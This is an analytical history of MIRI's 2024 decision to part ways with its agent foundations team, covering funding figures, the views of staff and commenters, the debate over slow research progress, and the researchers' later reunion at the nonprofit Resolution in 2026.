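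The reason MIRI gave is probably sincere, because staff had been describing the same pessimism for years. But MIRI kept the team for most of that time, so pessimism alone does not explain why the team left in June 2024 and not in 2021. By 2024 MIRI also had a new chief executive and a different strategy, and Soares and Yudkowsky were busy with public advocacy. If "sponsored" meant that the team depended on them to champion it, their loss of interest would have mattered more once the rest of the institute had a different purpose.

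Official statements are good evidence of which reasons an organisation's leaders were willing to give, and when, but much weaker evidence of how important those reasons were compared with any that nobody wanted to publish, such as a disagreement about management. A polite farewell would read much the same whether the parting was friendly or bitter. MIRI also did not say in its announcement whether Garrabrant and his colleagues agreed with the decision or had any say in it.

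### Whether MIRI could afford the team

The accounts offer only weak support for a shortage of money as the explanation. In December 2024 MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and finish with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. This met its goal of keeping at least two years' worth, so it dropped its plans for a formal fundraiser.

The leaders did not have those figures in June. Earlier in the year they had expected the reserves to fall below the two-year target by December. The reserves held up because MIRI's investments did well and MIRI spent less than expected, though the team's departure may have accounted for some of that saving. MIRI also did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for policy and communications, so some caution would have been reasonable.

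Still, MIRI expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, which is $0.9 million to $1.4 million more than in 2024. It has not published what the agent foundations team cost, but if the figure was around $1 million a year, MIRI was about to add roughly that much to its budget for other things. Fiscal sponsorship would have removed most of the cost anyway. It looks as though the leaders could have afforded the team and preferred to spend the money elsewhere. This fits a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) in which a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, said the institute decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the resources.

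Money did become tighter, but too late to have affected the decision made in June 2024. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left, and it launched its first fundraiser in six years. The fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and the reserves roughly tripled.

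At the end of 2025, after the team had left, MIRI was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. General pessimism about alignment research therefore cannot fully explain why its leaders chose not to keep this team.

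## What team members and other researchers said about the ending

Demski wrote the fullest account of the ending by anyone on the team. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, he said that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. MIRI's announcement used the phrase "parting ways", which could describe a joint decision, but "eliminated" leaves little doubt that Demski thought the decision was MIRI's. He took part in the discussions beforehand, but he did not say what he had argued for or whether his colleagues had wanted the same thing.

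In his post, he accused nobody of treating the team badly and mentioned that several people at MIRI had encouraged him to continue roughly the same work. Neither Garrabrant nor Eisenstat appears to have published an account of the departure.

Demski planned to spend most of his time on tiling, which he described as the question of which properties an agent keeps when it can modify itself. A reader asked whether this meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski replied that it did not necessarily mean that, since an AI system might preserve only what makes it safe and radically change everything else. He thought avoiding harmful self-modification depended mainly on whether an agent could trust itself, so he was looking for the conditions under which that trust is justified.

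He also wanted to work more openly. Years of highly secretive research had left him somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with a good enough result, but it had never been clear to him what. He still thought some work should stay secret, mainly work that could make AI dangerously capable. But secret research gets less feedback, and he believed this had slowed it down significantly, though he noted that some at MIRI disagreed.

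If he was right, MIRI's secrecy policy partly caused its slow progress, so that slow progress is weaker evidence of how hard the subject is. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the team published a good deal of its work, including "Embedded Agency" and Garrabrant's papers on factored sets.

### The argument under the June newsletter

In the comments under MIRI's announcement, one reader understood why agent foundations did not suit an institute that was now campaigning for a pause in AI development, but was surprised that MIRI would not even host the team under fiscal sponsorship. The reader argued that a pause is useful because people can use the extra time. Even if the plan was to wait for genetically enhanced humans to solve alignment, the reader added, MIRI would presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible.

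Another reader argued that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment. On this view, if the rate is zero, a ten-year pause achieves no more than a one-year pause. This measure leaves out other uses of the time, such as enhancing human intelligence, and does not determine which organisation should employ the researchers. It is still a good argument against stopping the research everywhere.

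Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, did not want that. He told the first reader that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was net positive that the research existed. In another discussion, he wrote that a pause would not be a permanent solution, but that with luck and well-designed laws it might give humanity quite a few decades. He wanted people to spend that time working on human enhancement, and plausibly on alignment.

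His answer is more informative than the official announcement because it distinguishes between thinking that the world was better off with agent foundations research and thinking that MIRI should pay for it. MIRI's leaders could think the first without the second. In 2022, however, a MIRI staff member had written that an idea with even a tiny scrap of hope was worth funding, at MIRI or elsewhere. By 2024, either the leaders had less hope for the research than that, or MIRI required more hope before it would fund something. The second seems more likely to me given how MIRI's priorities had changed, and it fits Bensinger's remark about net value.

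Bensinger also wrote that MIRI was open to hosting projects that were promising and unlikely to happen anywhere else. The team had no other host in June 2024, so it seems to have met the second condition. He did not explain why the leaders had rejected fiscal sponsorship.

A third commenter at first thought dropping the team was a really bad move and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided they would be better off in an organisation devoted to agent foundations than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". A separate organisation would let them raise their own money, manage themselves and set their own agendas. Someone else added that separation would free MIRI to be more controversial and let the researchers approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

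This is the best argument for the split, but it depended on a new organisation being formed. The third commenter had spent a few weeks helping the researchers look for fiscal sponsorship and said that they had not yet "cohered around a leadership structure or agenda". Another participant did not think they should try to, and preferred an umbrella organisation for people following their own ideas. The third commenter's account suggests that Garrabrant's position as research lead did not automatically carry over once MIRI stopped employing the group. It also fits his earlier remark that the four members did research in quite different ways.

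### Whether slow progress meant a hard problem

MIRI was pessimistic partly because alignment researchers had achieved so little. Garrabrant and Wentworth had argued about what to infer from this in December 2021, in the exchange where Garrabrant also divided MIRI's history into three eras.

Wentworth gave his own plan a better than 50% chance of working in time, although his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was only about 10 to 15 years. Garrabrant thought MIRI's record should make Wentworth somewhat less confident. He argued that MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that its lack of progress should count at least as much as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's programme for half as long. MIRI had averaged about four public-facing researchers over a decade, or roughly 40 researcher-years, so by this reasoning Wentworth should treat its record as at least 20 researcher-years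 of slow progress on his own problem.

Garrabrant did not think this was a large adjustment. He also thought it plausible that the problem would get significantly more attention over the next decade, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers.

Wentworth replied that MIRI had mostly not been aiming at a general theory of agency. His most interesting example was logical induction, because he agreed that its central criterion looked like part of such a theory and would probably apply even to a bacterium. But he did not expect it to reveal much about a bacterium that older theorems had not. He thought it was mainly useful for agents that reason about themselves, and that people who wanted a general theory would not have focused so heavily on that one difficulty. He had also found the general problem tractable when he worked on it directly.

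Both arguments have weaknesses. Garrabrant's factor of a half is a rough judgement about how similar two programmes are, and Wentworth relied on his own impression of how well his work was going. Wentworth conceded that if he had expected self-reference to be the main obstacle, he would have taken an approach much more like MIRI's.

They agreed that a real solution to tiling would have to bring a lot of general theory with it, but that one could make progress on the general theory without solving tiling. Wentworth would be suspicious of any tiling result that came without such progress. If they are right, Demski chose one of the harder places to start, though a success there would be worth more.

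The exchange only modestly supports the view that agent foundations was hopeless. Twenty researcher-years is not much for a new branch of mathematics, and the person who led the research did not think its record justified a drastic conclusion. But MIRI's leaders had more evidence than Wentworth because they could see the unpublished work. They were also asking whether the research would finish in time, which it might not even if the problem was tractable.

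### What the exit did to the field's reputation

A theorist whom MIRI used to fund later argued that its withdrawal had damaged more than one team. MIRI had invented and promoted the agent foundations agenda, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. The theorist thought that any serious attempt at alignment would need a mathematical understanding of agents. In the theorist's view, MIRI had made important progress but had missed the chance to do much more, for reasons that included an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little engagement with earlier research.

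These criticisms come from a theorist who has a stake in the field's reputation but also knows MIRI first-hand. The theorist had not felt comfortable making them while on MIRI's payroll, though MIRI had never applied any pressure to keep quiet.

At least one online discussion went the way the theorist described. A commenter argued that because MIRI had plenty of money and long experience, its decision not to fund this research should count in discussions of other neglected approaches to AI safety. The person who replied agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the work MIRI had been funding probably would not yield many useful results, but did not think this was true of all agent foundations research. One exception they gave was Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which studies how agents form simplified concepts of the world and whether different agents tend to arrive at the same ones.

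The commenter's inference is partly reasonable, since MIRI's leaders knew the research well and had good reason to want it to succeed. But Bensinger was explaining what MIRI should support, and he thought the research was worth having. Treating the exit as a judgment that the whole approach is worthless attributes a stronger view to MIRI than he expressed.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, was much more positive when a potential donor asked which of the institute's past projects had been major successes. In his personal opinion, the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency. He was answering questions under a fundraising appeal, which is a natural place to speak well of past projects, but he also said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had resulted in essentially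 nothing.

Sabien's verdict is compatible with that of MIRI's leaders. He judged the team by its research and its influence on other people's thinking, while they asked whether more such research would help prevent a catastrophe in the time available. He also said that projects at MIRI pretty much only have a chance when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. He was speaking generally, but his point would help explain why the team became vulnerable once Soares and Yudkowsky had moved on.

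### From independent grants to Resolution

The hoped-for new home did not appear quickly. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but AFFINE received relatively little money. One person involved said the researchers would probably have to keep applying for funding separately.

The AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar took place near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with Demski among the mentors. In a later funding application, AFFINE said it planned another seminar or fellowship and, in the long term, a hub that would create and support research organisations. Training is useful for bringing people into the field, but it is not the same as paying experienced researchers to work together.

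Benson-Tilsen kept writing about agents that remain stable when they examine themselves. His *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* considers an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which changes its beliefs with new evidence but never changes its rules for updating them. He argues that this reasoner does not solve the problem, even though it seems to stay the same while it learns, because its changes are not deep. He also argues that giving it goals would not remove the difficulty.

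Eisenstat may have stayed at MIRI or returned. A copy of MIRI's staff page on the Longterm Wiki, with a photograph uploaded in March 2026, lists him under research, while Demski is missing from his place in the alphabetical list. MIRI's page has been out of date before, but somebody had apparently removed Demski and kept Eisenstat. The June 2024 announcement named only Garrabrant "and others", so it does not rule out Eisenstat having stayed.

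A former manager of MIRI's communications team wrote in 2026 that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research. The manager had left on good terms early that year to study natural abstractions with Wentworth.

A much larger opportunity came in June 2026, when Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, helped launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it brought together researchers from the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend had launched another company called Sequent about a month before they launched theirs.

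In its founding statement, Resolution said it hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to support many lines of research at once, all of which might fail. Irving had written in *Reflections on AISI* that no single line of research was very likely to work. MIRI's leaders had also doubted individual research directions, but Irving and his colleagues took this as a reason to fund a wide range of them. They also had far more money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, whose grants to MIRI had been far smaller.

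Three of the four main members of the old team then reunited. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced a group of himself, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni that would continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when agents can trust one another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen did not name a leader. Resolution's research directors report to Irving but have substantial control over their own areas, which gives the researchers some of the independence that the 2024 commenter had wanted for them.

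Gillen agreed with most of MIRI's reasoning for changing its strategy. He thought the work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrived soon, and that delaying such AI was generally more important than technical safety research. But he still saw value in continuing to work gradually on the problem.

The researchers joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up their work. The third commenter of 2024 had already planned to argue, in the unpublished open letter, that this kind of theory should be ready for a period when AI could help with research. That argument is stronger now that AI can settle well-known open problems in mathematics. Resolution pointed out that an AI model had recently disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But that conjecture already had a precise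 statement, and agent foundations researchers often do not know what they should be trying to prove. An AI could attempt Garrabrant's open question about whether an algorithm can always work out an order in time from independence facts, but it could not yet do the same for the question of what it means for an agent inside the world to have a choice, because nobody has found the right definitions. Resolution's founders made the same distinction, suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and said that AI still lacked the judgement of the best human researchers. Bensinger was more doubtful. He thought an AI capable enough to help greatly with alignment might be too capable to trust, and that its ideas would be hard to check. Gillen was unsure how much AI would help but thought it was worth trying.
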